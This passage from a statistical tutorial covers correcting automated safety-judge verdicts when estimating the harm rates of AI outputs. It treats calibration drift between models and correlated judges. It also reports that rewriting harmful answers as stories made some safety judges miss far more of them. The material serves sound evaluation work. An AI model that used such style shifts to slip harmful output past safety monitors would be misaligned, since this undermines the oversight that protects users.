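| Harmless, weighted to the pool | 1,800 | 95,060 | 1.9% |

The judge's sensitivity in the pool is therefore about 0.382, not 0.952, and its specificity is 0.981. These figures give a Rogan-Gladen estimate of 3.1%, the same as before. The weights already assume transportability, so this agreement is not independent evidence. But the calculation shows that the judge misses more than 60% of the harm.

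The corrected sensitivity is very uncertain because it depends on only ten harmful outputs that the judge missed. It would be 0.55 if the graders had found five such outputs and 0.29 if they had found fifteen. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* is a simulation study of this problem.

If the graders see only flagged outputs, as in the main stage of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, nobody can estimate the judge's sensitivity. The paper corrects reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged outputs that people found harmful. This removes false alarms but counts every unflagged output as harmless. In the running example, this correction would give a failure rate of 1.2% instead of 3.1%.

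### When error rates carry over and harm rates don't

Rogan-Gladen is the better method when harm is more common in the graded outputs than in the ungraded pool but the judge has the same error rates in both. Suppose people grade 1,000 random outputs from a testing exercise and find 400 harmful. The judge's sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.98, both in the exercise and in a pool where 1% of outputs are harmful.

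In the exercise, 96% of the graded outputs that the judge flags are harmful, as are 12% of those it doesn't flag. The judge flags 2.8% of the pool. Applying those harm rates to the pool gives an estimated failure rate of 14.3%, while the Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the correct 1%.

The harm rates don't carry over because they depend on how common harm is. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for flagged cases:

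$$P(Y=1\mid\text{flag})=\frac{s\theta}{s\theta+(1-t)(1-\theta)}$$

With the same judge, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful falls from 96% in the exercise to 29% in the pool, because false alarms from the pool's many harmless outputs outnumber the true detections.

So the evaluator needs to know how the graded outputs were chosen. If they were chosen from the pool by verdict, the harm rate for each verdict also applies to the ungraded outputs. If they were chosen by their true status, such as 200 confirmed incidents and 200 outputs known to be harmless, the judge's error rates apply instead. Both kinds of rate may differ if the graded set comes from another model or another kind of prompt.

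When the graded set is a random draw from the pool, both assumptions hold, so the evaluator can choose the more precise method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in this case, an estimate based on the harm rate among outputs with each verdict has the smallest possible variance in large samples, and that the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a larger variance.

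The two methods' standard errors can differ a lot. For 1,000 random grades from the pool in the running example, the standard error would be about 0.51 points using the harm rates and 1.4 points using Rogan-Gladen. Averaging the grades and ignoring the judge would give a standard error of 0.55 points.

Having to estimate a judge's error rates can also make it harder to show that a model is safe enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit, using a small random set of human grades to estimate the judge's error rates. With the running example's corrected error rates, the judge would flag 3.7% of a pool in which 5% of outputs were harmful. It actually flagged 3.0%, which looks low enough to pass a 5% limit. But with 1,000 random grades and a 5% risk of passing an unsafe model, the test requires a flagged share below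 2.7%. If the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, a share of up to 3.6% would pass. Without the judge, the 1,000 human grades would be enough to pass the pool, because only about 31 of the graded outputs would be harmful.

Feng and colleagues accept some loss of statistical power in exchange for explicit estimates of the judge's error rates, which help an evaluator choose a judge. Their test still beats direct grading when the judge is good enough.

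### Sharing one calibration across models

Stable error rates are attractive because it seems an evaluator could measure them on one model's graded outputs, then use them to correct the judge's verdicts on every later model without more grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied what happens when the error rates differ slightly between models.

Suppose the evaluator measures the judge's sensitivity *s*₀ and specificity *t*₀ on one set of outputs, with *J*₀ = *s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1, and uses them to correct the verdicts on model *a*, for which the true values are *s*ₐ and *t*ₐ. With large samples, the error in the corrected rate is

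$$B_a=\frac{1}{J_0}\Bigl[\theta_a\,\Delta s-(1-\theta_a)\,\Delta t\Bigr],\qquad \Delta s=s_a-s_0,\quad \Delta t=t_a-t_0$$

Dividing by *J*₀ magnifies any mismatch. A judge with a *J* of 0.2 shrinks a true difference between two models to a fifth of its size, so the correction multiplies both the observed difference and the errors by five. Fiedler shows that any method that shares one calibration between models has this problem, including prediction-powered inference.

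In Fiedler's simulations, the two models' true accuracies differed by 5 percentage points, and the judge had a *J* of 0.3 for one of them. The error of the shared correction grew with the gap between the judge's *J* for the two models. When the gap reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often.

Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives the true accuracies. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right one. In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The estimates of this difference, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

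| Judge | Raw verdicts | Error rates from Qwen only | Separate error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher, and the shared correction made the error two or three times larger, with the true value well outside its intervals. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Putting Mistral Large's error rates into the formula gives a bias of about −46 points in Gemma 3's accuracy, which accounts for most of the actual error of −52 points.

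Separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered estimates with labels for each model got the direction of the difference right but put its size at 13 to 15 points, roughly three times the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's *J* for each model and the difference between the two values. This gave clear warning in biology, where *J* was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma 3, but not in mathematics. There, neither judge's *J* differed significantly between the models, yet the shared correction gave accuracy differences of −8.9 and −5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero, when the true difference was 0.3 points. Checking *J* for each model also requires human labels for each model, which loses much of the saving in labelling that made a shared calibration attractive.

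Most of the biology answers were correct, so the mismatch in sensitivity caused most of the error there. When a judge is used to detect a rare harm, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. In the running example, where *J* is 0.36, an error of one percentage point in specificity moves the estimated failure rate by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the rate itself, while a one-point error in sensitivity moves it by less than 0.1 points.

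### Why a judge's errors change

Models write differently, and some judges react to the writing as well as to the content. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. Human annotators gave almost exactly the same labels after the rewriting. Here is the share of harmful answers that four safety judges missed:

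| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Each percentage is based on 50 answers, so the smaller changes may be chance. Storytelling tripled HarmBench's misses, however, and had almost no effect on Llama Guard's. (Llama Guard did flag more harmless stories, 18% instead of 12%.)

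Later work is more mixed. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that models built to screen for unsafe content scored paraphrases differently, and that smaller models varied more. But *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changes of tone alone reversed only about 2% of correct verdicts for its two most sensitive judges, and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges.

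Reversing even 2% of verdicts can matter when harm is rare, if the reversals are false alarms and one file has the tone that triggers them. A judge's sensitivity to style does not bias the estimate if the two files have the same mix of styles.

A judge may also have learned cues that become less reliable as models change. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) notes that models commonly apologise when they refuse, so an apology is strongly correlated with a safe answer. If a newer model refuses without apologising, a judge that relies on apologies could make different errors on it than on older models.

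*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the topic and the model that wrote the output, and was on average only slightly better than chance. But another judge had already flagged every output tested, so the easy refusals were missing. The same judges would probably score much higher on an ordinary pool of outputs.

### Error rates that depend on the kind of output

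A judge's average error rates can differ between two models even if it treats individual outputs consistently. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful short answers and 40% of harmful long ones. Its sensitivity will be 80% for a model that gives four short harmful answers for every long one, and 50% for a model with the opposite ratio.

Ameur and colleagues develop this into a theorem on what they call transport bias. They assume that, for outputs with the same characteristics and the same true grade, the judge's verdict doesn't depend on which AI agent produced them. The bias is then the *B*ₐ above, with *s*ₐ and *t*ₐ averaged over the outputs that agent *a* produces. The correction ranks two agents in the wrong order whenever the difference between their biases outweighs the true difference in their success rates.

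Automated judges' ability to recognise successes can vary widely with the length of the run. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges that graded AI agents on web tasks, though they did not rerun it. The judges recognised 84–88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18–48% among the longest third.

They tested the consequences on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, repeated 250 times. The usual correction got a generous start, because the researchers gave it the judge's true average error rates on the calibration data, with no sampling error. These were the results:

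| Method | Average error | Share of 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of error rates for all agents | 16.8 points | 1.6% |
| True error rates for each kind of run | 1.8 points | 93.9% |
| Random audit, same chance for every run | 2.3 points | 93.9% |
| Random audit, more grades where outcomes were uncertain | 2.1 points | 95.0% |

With one pair of error rates, the largest bias for any agent was 24.5 points, and the method never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Both audits kept the bias below 0.3 points.

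The size of the failure depends on how Ameur and colleagues built the benchmark, so it doesn't predict the size for real agents. The audits' success depends less on the simulation, because people grade a random sample of the runs being evaluated and the evaluator no longer has to assume that the judge's errors carry over from other runs. Using separate error rates for each kind of run also works, but it requires enough human grades of each kind, and getting enough was the difficulty in the 48-cell experiment.

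Calling the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't fix the problem. If the judge is right 80% of the time on short runs and 40% on long ones, the majority of three independent calls is right about 90% of the time on short runs and 35% on long ones, so the gap grows from 40 points to about 54.

### Estimating harm from agreement between judges

With several judges, an evaluator can try to estimate their error rates with no human grades at all. The method is the one that record linkage uses to estimate *m* and *u* without known matches. Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, describe the Fellegi-Sunter model as a latent class model, meaning one in which every case belongs to a class that nobody observes. In linkage the hidden class is whether two records match, and here it is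 whether an output is harmful:

| Linking records | Combining judges |
|---|---|
| A pair of records | An output |
| The records truly match | The output is truly harmful |
| Field *i* agrees | Judge *i* flags the output |
| *m*-probability | Sensitivity |
| *u*-probability | 1 − specificity |
| Share of pairs that match | Harm rate |
| Field independence | Judge independence |

Three judges are enough if they err independently, just as three independent fields are enough in record linkage. Their verdicts give seven numbers from which to estimate seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the harm rate), whereas two judges' verdicts give only three numbers for five unknowns.

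Ameur and colleagues give an explicit solution. Let *c*ⱼₖ be the covariance between the verdicts of judges *j* and *k*, and let *T* be the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own flagging rates. If the judges are independent given the true grade, their verdicts are correlated only because they all respond to that grade, so

$$c_{jk}=\theta(1-\theta)J_jJ_k,\qquad T=\theta(1-\theta)(1-2\theta)J_1J_2J_3$$

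Squaring *T* and dividing by the three covariances cancels the judges' *J*s:

$$\frac{T^2}{c_{12}c_{13}c_{23}}=\frac{(1-2\theta)^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}=\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}-4$$

The evaluator can calculate the left-hand side from the verdicts alone. Two harm rates satisfy the equation, such as 10% and 90%. If every judge is better than chance, *T* is positive when fewer than half of the outputs are harmful, so its sign shows which rate is correct.

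For example, suppose 10% of outputs are harmful, and each of three judges has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Every covariance is 0.0441 and *T* is 0.0247, so the ratio is 7.11. θ(1 − θ) is therefore 0.09, and the harm rate is 10%. The covariances then give each judge's *J*, and the flagging rates give the sensitivities and specificities. With more judges, the evaluator would normally fit the model by EM, as in record linkage.

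### When judges make the same mistakes

Now suppose that 5% of the harmless outputs are something like crime fiction, which all three judges always flag, while each judge's overall sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The same calculation now gives a harm rate of 13.9% instead of 10%. It also overestimates the judges' sensitivity, at 0.88, and specificity, at 0.95. The method counts the judges' agreement about crime fiction as evidence that the fiction is harmful and the judges are accurate.

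Shared blind spots have the opposite effect. If half the harmful outputs are so subtle that every judge flags them no more often than harmless ones, the method estimates a harm rate of 5%. The model fits the verdicts perfectly, and adding more judges with the same blind spot would not reveal the mistake.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why tests may be dependent. They may work in a similar way, or they may all be more sensitive to severe cases. Both reasons apply to judges. Besides training data, many judges share architectures and prompts, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* points out. Even judges with nothing in common would tend to catch the same blatant harms and miss the same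 subtle ones.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

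independent judges. With the overall average of 0.36, the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6. The formula also sets a ceiling of 1/ρ, or 2.8, however many similar judges the evaluator adds. These figures come from product data, and the correlations may be different for harmful content.

Can an evaluator detect the dependence from the verdicts? With three judges, the model uses up all seven numbers, so nothing is left to test it with. With four or more, the evaluator can use a check that Daggy and colleagues applied to patient records. They fitted the independence model, calculated the correlation it implied for every pair of fields, and compared this with the observed correlation. In their experience, a difference above about 0.05 suggests dependence. Telephone number and postal code differed by 0.155, and allowing for this cut the number of declared matches from 1,152 to 1,082. (They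 didn't check which of the two figures was closer to the truth.)

The check can reveal that two judges share a quirk, for instance because they run on the same underlying model, but it misses a blind spot like the subtle harm above, which leaves no unexplained correlation. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that researchers often can't tell whether dependence exists, or whether it affects both the diseased and the healthy.

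An evaluator could instead assume a limit on the dependence and report every harm rate consistent with it. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the true success rate was 52.5% and the independence method gave 50.2%. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. This range includes the true rate but is wide, and the limit has to come from outside evidence, such as human grades.

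They also compared the three-judge method with a random audit in which people graded 10% of the runs. As the judges became more dependent on one another, the three-judge method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while the audit's stayed between 0.6 and 1.0. They recommend the audit whenever there is money for human grades, with the three-judge method as a secondary check.

Once the evaluator has human grades, correlated judges are much less of a problem, and even poor ones can be useful. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested panels of judges on four benchmarks where judges choose the better of two answers. After calibration on labelled examples, the full panel gave better probabilities than the three or five most accurate judges on all four benchmarks. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one right 70% of the time, because calibration can reverse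 its verdicts.

Li's mathematical results assume independent judges, but the advantage also held in tests that removed near-duplicate judges from the same family. All the tests split each benchmark at random into calibration and evaluation parts, so they don't measure how well a calibrated panel works when the graded outputs come from a different source than the ungraded ones.

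## Relating grades to a variable recorded only in the pool

After estimating the pool's overall failure rate, an evaluator may want to know how harm relates to a variable recorded only in the pool, such as whether the user complained. If outputs that drew a complaint are often harmful, reading complaints is an easy way to find failures.

Suppose that users complained about 30% of the flagged outputs in the pool and 5% of the unflagged ones. If the graded set's harm rates carry over to the pool, the evaluator has these counts:

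| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful (estimated) | 1,200 | 1,940 | 3,140 |
| Drew a complaint | 900 | 4,850 | 5,750 |
| Harmful and drew a complaint | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The bottom row would answer the question, but no record in either file contains both a grade and a complaint.

### What a matched file assumes

Matching will still fill in the bottom row. If the evaluator gives each pool output the grade of a random donor with the same verdict, about 40% of the 900 flagged outputs with complaints will receive a harmful grade, as will about 2% of the 4,850 unflagged ones. That makes 360 + 97 = 457 harmful grades among the 5,750 outputs with complaints, or 7.9%.

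This figure depends entirely on the CIA, which in symbols is

$$f(y,z\mid x)=f(y\mid x)\,f(z\mid x)$$

The evaluator chose donors by verdict alone, so harmful and harmless outputs with the same verdict have the same complaint rate in the matched file, apart from chance. Overall, 14.6% of the harmful outputs in the file drew complaints, against 5.5% of the harmless ones, but this difference comes entirely from the verdict, because flagged outputs are more often harmful and also draw more complaints. The matched file therefore provides no evidence on whether users complain more about harmful outputs than about harmless ones with the same verdict.

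An analyst can easily mistake this assumption for a finding. *Statistical matching using fractional imputation* points out that if an analyst uses such a file to predict *Z* from *X* and the imputed *Y*, the estimated coefficient of *Y* will be zero. Someone who received the completed file without knowing how it was made could report that users don't react to harm after controlling for the verdict.

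Sims argued, in a comment published with Kadane's paper, that an analyst who accepts the CIA doesn't need to match records at all. The analyst can multiply the counts directly:

$$\frac{1{,}200\times900}{3{,}000}+\frac{1{,}940\times4{,}850}{97{,}000}=360+97$$

Sims thought this would be cheaper than matching and probably more accurate, and it makes standard errors easier to calculate. Kadane replied that this was unsurprising if the CIA held, but that he had proposed matching for cases where it might not.

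### What the two files leave open

Kadane showed that when the variables have a joint normal distribution, the two files are enough to estimate every mean, variance and covariance except the covariance of *Y* and *Z*. The other estimates rule out some values of that covariance, because no real data set could have those values and the other estimates together. The data provide no evidence for choosing among the remaining values, so a Bayesian analyst's beliefs about the covariance within that range are the same after seeing the data as before.

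For yes-or-no variables, the feasible range comes from the Fréchet bounds. Within each group of outputs with the same *X*,

$$\max\{0,\;P(Y{=}1\mid x)+P(Z{=}1\mid x)-1\}\;\le\;P(Y{=}1,Z{=}1\mid x)\;\le\;\min\{P(Y{=}1\mid x),\;P(Z{=}1\mid x)\}$$

The flagged outputs include 1,200 harmful and 1,800 harmless ones, so anywhere from none to all of the 900 complaints about flagged outputs could concern harmful outputs. Among the unflagged outputs, anywhere from none to all of the 1,940 harmful ones could have drawn a complaint. The number of complaints that concern harmful outputs is therefore between 0 and 2,840, or between 0 and 49% of all complaints.

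The data don't show whether users complained more often about harmful outputs or harmless ones. At one extreme, they could have complained about none of the harmful outputs and 5.9% of the harmless ones, and at the other, about 90% and 3.0%. Knowing the judge's verdict barely helps. From the pool's totals alone, at most 55% of the outputs users complained about could be harmful.

This range also does not account for sampling error. The upper limit depends heavily on the 2% harm rate among unflagged outputs, which is based on just ten harmful outputs in the graded set. An approximate 95% interval for that rate goes up to 3.2%, and a rate that high would raise the upper limit from 49% to about 70%.

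For correlations, the corresponding range is

$$\rho_{XY}\rho_{XZ}\pm\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XY}^2)(1-\rho_{XZ}^2)}$$

and the CIA picks its midpoint if the variables are normal. In an example from Rässler, the shared variable has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with the other two. Their correlation with each other could still be anything from 0.46 to 0.98, with 0.72 in the middle. If both known correlations were 0.5, the range would run from −0.5 to 1.

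These limits hold for any distribution, but they can be much too wide for yes-or-no variables. In the running example, they allow the correlation between harm and complaints to range from −0.84 to 0.98, whereas the Fréchet bounds allow only −0.04 to 0.66.

Severity scores are harder, because the tightest possible bounds depend on the whole distribution of each variable at every value of *X*. Jiang and Janson (2025), in *Semiparametric Inference for Partially Identifiable Data Fusion Estimands via Double Machine Learning*, derived simpler bounds that need only means and variances. For the average product of *Y* and *Z*, from which the analyst can calculate a correlation, they are

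$$E[m_Y(X)\,m_Z(X)]\pm E\left[\sqrt{v_Y(X)\,v_Z(X)}\right]$$

where *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of each variable given *X*. Ordinary machine-learning models can estimate these, and the method then corrects for the models' errors and adds a margin for sampling error at both ends.

Jiang and Janson tried this on consumption and housing wealth, which were recorded in separate American surveys in 1979. In a regression of wealth on consumption and demographic variables, the 95% interval for the coefficient of consumption was 0.31 to 1.10 with linear models and 0.35 to 1.05 with random forests. Both intervals are above zero, so bounds can sometimes establish the direction of a relationship between variables that were never recorded together.

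Their method doesn't need the CIA, but it assumes that, among records with the same *X*, the file a record is in is unrelated to *Y* or *Z*. The theory also assumes that the two files are roughly similar in size, which isn't true of 1,000 grades and a pool of 100,000. For yes-or-no grades, the Fréchet bounds are simpler and tighter. For the complaints, the formula above would give an upper limit of 71%, compared with 49% from the Fréchet bounds.

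### How matching has done in tests

To test matching, researchers usually take a data set that contains *X*, *Y* and *Z* together, split it into two files, match them, and compare the result with the original.

Barr, Stewart and Turner (1982), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Statistical Matching Methodologies*, did this with 12 artificial populations, only some of which satisfied the CIA. From each population they drew 100 pairs of files with 200 records per file, and they matched every pair in six ways, for a total of 7,200 merges. They then created 50 matched files from samples of a real survey of income and education, using the full survey as the truth.

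They concluded that matching worked well in some cases but not in others. Constrained matching on absolute differences was the best method then in use, while other distance measures from the literature gave extremely poor matches on the real survey.

In a preliminary experiment, Barr and colleagues found that unconstrained matching could distort even the donor file's own variables. They matched 6,283 survey records to 7,144 tax returns that represented the same population. The matching raised total business income from the tax returns from $5.1 billion to $8.2 billion, because it used some returns too often and others not at all. Constrained matching prevents this, but it adds no information about the link between *Y* and *Z*.

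Other reviewers were harsher. Rodgers ran simulations in 1984 and concluded that matching might generally be unsuitable for finding how *Y* and *Z* are related. Paass, who called it "more an art than an exact and reliable technique" in 1985, advised using it only if the analyst could verify the CIA or replace it with additional information, and the demands on the data weren't very high. The National Research Council, which quoted both, concluded in 1991 that matching under the CIA without evidence for it was "very likely to misinform".

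A simulation by Rässler shows how this happens. She generated 5,000 records with a known correlation between *Y* and *Z*, split them into files of 3,000 and 2,000, and matched each recipient to its nearest donor. She repeated this 200 times for each of five correlations. She also tried a method that had access to 250 extra records containing all the variables:

| True correlation | Nearest-donor estimate | 95% intervals containing the truth | Estimate with 250 complete records | 95% intervals containing the truth |
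|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0% | 0.39 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0% | 0.49 | 96% |
| 0.58 (CIA holds) | 0.58 | 97% | 0.57 | 96% |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 77% | 0.59 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 0% | 0.80 | 99% |

Nearest-donor matching gave an estimate of 0.58 whatever the true value was. The intervals from the matched files were only about 0.06 wide, so their width did not indicate the error.

*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example with real rather than simulated data. In a 2019 Pew survey, 3,360 people said whether they had credit-card debt, a car loan, and investments outside their retirement accounts. If an analyst knew only how common each debt was, the share of people with both could be anything from 0 to 40.6%. Under the CIA, which here assumes that the two debts are unrelated among people with the same answer about investments,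 the estimate is 21.2%. The true share was 28.0%, so the estimate was about a quarter too low.

### When the shared variables predict well

Matching is easiest to justify when *X* predicts *Y* or *Z* so well that there is little room for any other link between *Y* and *Z*. Suppose the evaluator in the running example had a much better judge. Like the original judge, it flags 3,000 outputs, but 95% of those are harmful, compared with 0.3% of the rest. The overall harm rate is still about 3.1%, and the complaint rates are still 30% and 5%.

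Only 150 flagged outputs are harmless, so at least 750 of the 900 complaints about flagged outputs must now concern harmful ones. The unflagged outputs can add at most 291 more. The harmful share of complaints is therefore between 13% and 21%, a range of 8 points, compared with 49 points with the original judge. The CIA gives 15%, and an evaluator who needs only a rough figure could reasonably use it here.

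Rässler recommends judging a matched file by the width of the range. But she notes that Rodgers had shown that only an extremely high correlation narrows the range considerably.

Matching also has a practical defence. The National Academies' *Statistical Matching and Microsimulation Models*, the chapter that contains the 1991 verdict, says that matching seemed to be the only way to get information on many policy questions, given tight budgets, confidentiality rules and the burden on respondents. It recommends improving matching with extra data and sensitivity analysis instead of abandoning it. People can also use a matched file for analyses that nobody planned, and the National Academies expect it to give reasonable results if the CIA is roughly valid. The argument from necessity is weaker for an evaluator who has the text of the pool's outputs, since people can still grade more of them.

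How good the matched file has to be depends on its purpose. Rässler's four levels of validity, from strictest to weakest, correspond to different questions in the running example:

| What the file preserves | Question it can answer | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Each unit's true value | Is this particular output harmful? | *X* that determines the grade |
| 2. The joint distribution | How often are complaints about flagged outputs justified? | Transportability and the CIA |
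| 3. The correlations | How strongly are harm and complaints associated overall? | Transportability, and the CIA on average |
| 4. The donor file's distributions, including how *Y* varies with *X* | How often are flagged outputs harmful? | Transportability |

Here "justified" means that the output was harmful. The third level is easier to reach than the second because errors in different groups can cancel. The covariance of *Y* and *Z* has two parts:

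$$\operatorname{cov}(Y,Z)=E[\operatorname{cov}(Y,Z\mid X)]+\operatorname{cov}\bigl(E[Y\mid X],E[Z\mid X]\bigr)$$

A matched file reproduces only the second part, so its overall covariance is correct if the first part averages out to zero. Suppose 450 of the complaints about flagged outputs and 7 of those about unflagged outputs really concern harmful outputs. The matched file gives 360 and 97, which are both wrong, but their total of 457 is correct.

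Rässler points out that analysts can usually check only the fourth level. The German association for media analysis, for instance, required a fused file to preserve the original files' distributions of the shared and donated variables. A file can pass every such check and still have the wrong relationship between *Y* and *Z*.

### Using an instrumental variable

An evaluator can replace the conditional independence assumption (CIA) with an assumption about one of the shared variables. *Statistical matching using fractional imputation* uses that variable as an instrumental variable. It must be related to harm given the other shared variables, and unrelated to complaints given the true grade and the other shared variables.

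The only shared variable in the running example is the verdict, which is clearly related to harm. If it also meets the second condition, users complain about harmful outputs at some rate *c*₁ and about harmless ones at some rate *c*₀, regardless of the verdict. The two observed complaint rates then give two equations:

$$0.30=0.40\,c_1+0.60\,c_0,\qquad 0.05=0.02\,c_1+0.98\,c_0$$

The solution is *c*₁ = 69.5% and *c*₀ = 3.7%. About 2,180 of the 3,140 harmful outputs therefore drew a complaint, and these complaints are 38% of the total.

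The CIA gave 7.9% from the same data, and both answers fit the two files perfectly. The CIA assumes that harm is unrelated to complaints once the verdict is known, while the instrument requires the verdict to be unrelated to complaints once harm is known.

Neither assumption is very believable here. Users probably notice some harms that the judge misses, which would make 7.9% too low. But blatant harms are easier for both the judge and users to detect, so harmful outputs that the judge flags probably draw more complaints than those it misses. That would make 38% too high.

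A better instrument would change how often outputs are harmful without affecting users in any other way. An evaluator might use a safety filter that the developer switched on for a random half of conversations. But if the filter also made the answers less helpful, users would complain about that, and the second condition would fail. For repeated surveys, the paper suggests using last year's answer as an instrument for this year's, assuming that last year's answer affects next year's only through this year's.

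The same assumption can improve the imputed grades. In fractional imputation, each pool output's weights for harmful and harmless start at the graded set's rates. The program uses those weights to estimate *c*₁ and *c*₀, adjusts the weights according to whether the user complained, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For outputs with a complaint, the final weight on harmful is 93% if the output was flagged and 28% if it wasn't. Under the CIA, these weights would have stayed at 40% and 2%.

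### Assuming a strength for the link

Without a good instrument, the evaluator can assume different strengths for the missing link and see how much the answer changes. For yes-or-no variables, a convenient measure is the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3 means that, among outputs with the same verdict, the odds of a complaint are three times as high for harmful outputs as for harmless ones. Using the same odds ratio for flagged and unflagged outputs gives these results:

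| Assumed odds ratio | Harmful share of complaints |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4.2% |
| 1 (the CIA) | 7.9% |
| 3 | 13.6% |
| 10 | 22.7% |
| 60 (about what the instrument implies) | 38% |

If the evaluator would act the same way at 8% as at 23%, the uncertainty about the link may not matter. Kadane recommended repeating the match for many assumed covariances and weighting each result by how plausible the covariance was. The National Research Council considered at least a rough sensitivity check essential.

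Multiple imputation combines the assumed strengths into a single estimate with a standard error. Rässler's version draws a value for the missing correlation from a prior distribution, draws the other parameters from the range that the data support, and then fills in the missing values at random. The analyst repeats this to create *m* completed files. The final estimate is the average over the files, and its variance is

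$$T=W+\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

where *W* is the average variance within a file and *B* is the variance between the files' estimates. If a single match under the CIA produces the only completed file, there is no *B*, so the uncertainty about the link disappears from the standard error.

In Rässler's simulations, this method gave accurate estimates, and its intervals contained the true correlations at least 96% of the time. She had supplied the correct value for the missing link, though, so her results are evidence for the imputation procedure but not for an analyst's ability to guess that value.

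Sims doubted that people have reliable intuitions about how large numbers of variables are related. Kadane thought the task was manageable because an expert only has to consider two variables at a time. An evaluator has to guess only one relationship, but the guess must be about users' behaviour after allowing for the verdict, and most people have no experience of that.

Using an AI model to estimate the missing relationship isn't obviously better. Wu and Xiao used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each survey answer, to predict the two debts in the Pew survey. Its predictions implied that 16.1% of people had both, while the CIA gave 21.2% and the true figure was 28.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the CIA calculation, which used the survey's own figures for how common each debt was, while Jev had to predict them. But Jev's predictions were also inconsistent. Predicting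 the car loan before the credit-card debt, instead of after it, moved 8.8% of the probability to different combinations of answers. Consistent probabilities would have given the same result in either order.

### The Schrödinger bridge

Koo, Lim and Sohn (2026), in *Statistical Matching via Schrödinger Bridge Beyond Conditional Independence*, choose the strength of the link with the help of a few complete records. Their method starts from the joint distribution that the CIA implies. The analyst supplies a cost *c*, which is low for combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* that seem to belong together. The method multiplies the probability of each combination by

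$$e^{-c(x,y,z)/\lambda}$$

and then rescales the result so that it still agrees with both files. A large λ leaves the distribution close to the CIA, and a small λ creates a strong link.

For a yes-or-no grade and complaint, this is the same as assuming an odds ratio. If the cost is 0 when harm and complaint agree and 1 when they don't, the odds ratio is *e*^(2/λ), whichever verdict the output has. Setting λ to 0.87 would give an odds ratio of 10 and reproduce the 22.7% in the table above. The bridge's advantage is that it also works for scores, categories and many variables at once.

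Koo and colleagues proved that, for normal variables, the bridge can recover the true joint distribution exactly with a suitable cost and the right λ. The cost they calculate from the two separate files works only if the unobserved relationship has the direction that the shared variables suggest.

They tested it on normal data in which *X* had a correlation of 0.5 with both *Y* and *Z*, so the CIA implied a correlation of 0.25 between *Y* and *Z*. They used 50 complete records to choose λ, filled in the missing values, and trained a model on the result to predict *Y*. The table gives the share of the variation in *Y* that each model explained on new data:

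| True correlation of *Y* and *Z* | Using *X* alone | Using the bridge | Trained on complete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26% | 72% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 26% | 44% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 21% | 26% |

The bridge improved the predictions substantially when the true link was much stronger than the CIA implied, but made them worse when the CIA was nearly right. Choosing λ with 10,000 complete records instead of 50 didn't prevent this, so the small number of complete records wasn't the cause. An evaluator would therefore need evidence of a strong link before using the bridge.

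### Observing grades and complaints together

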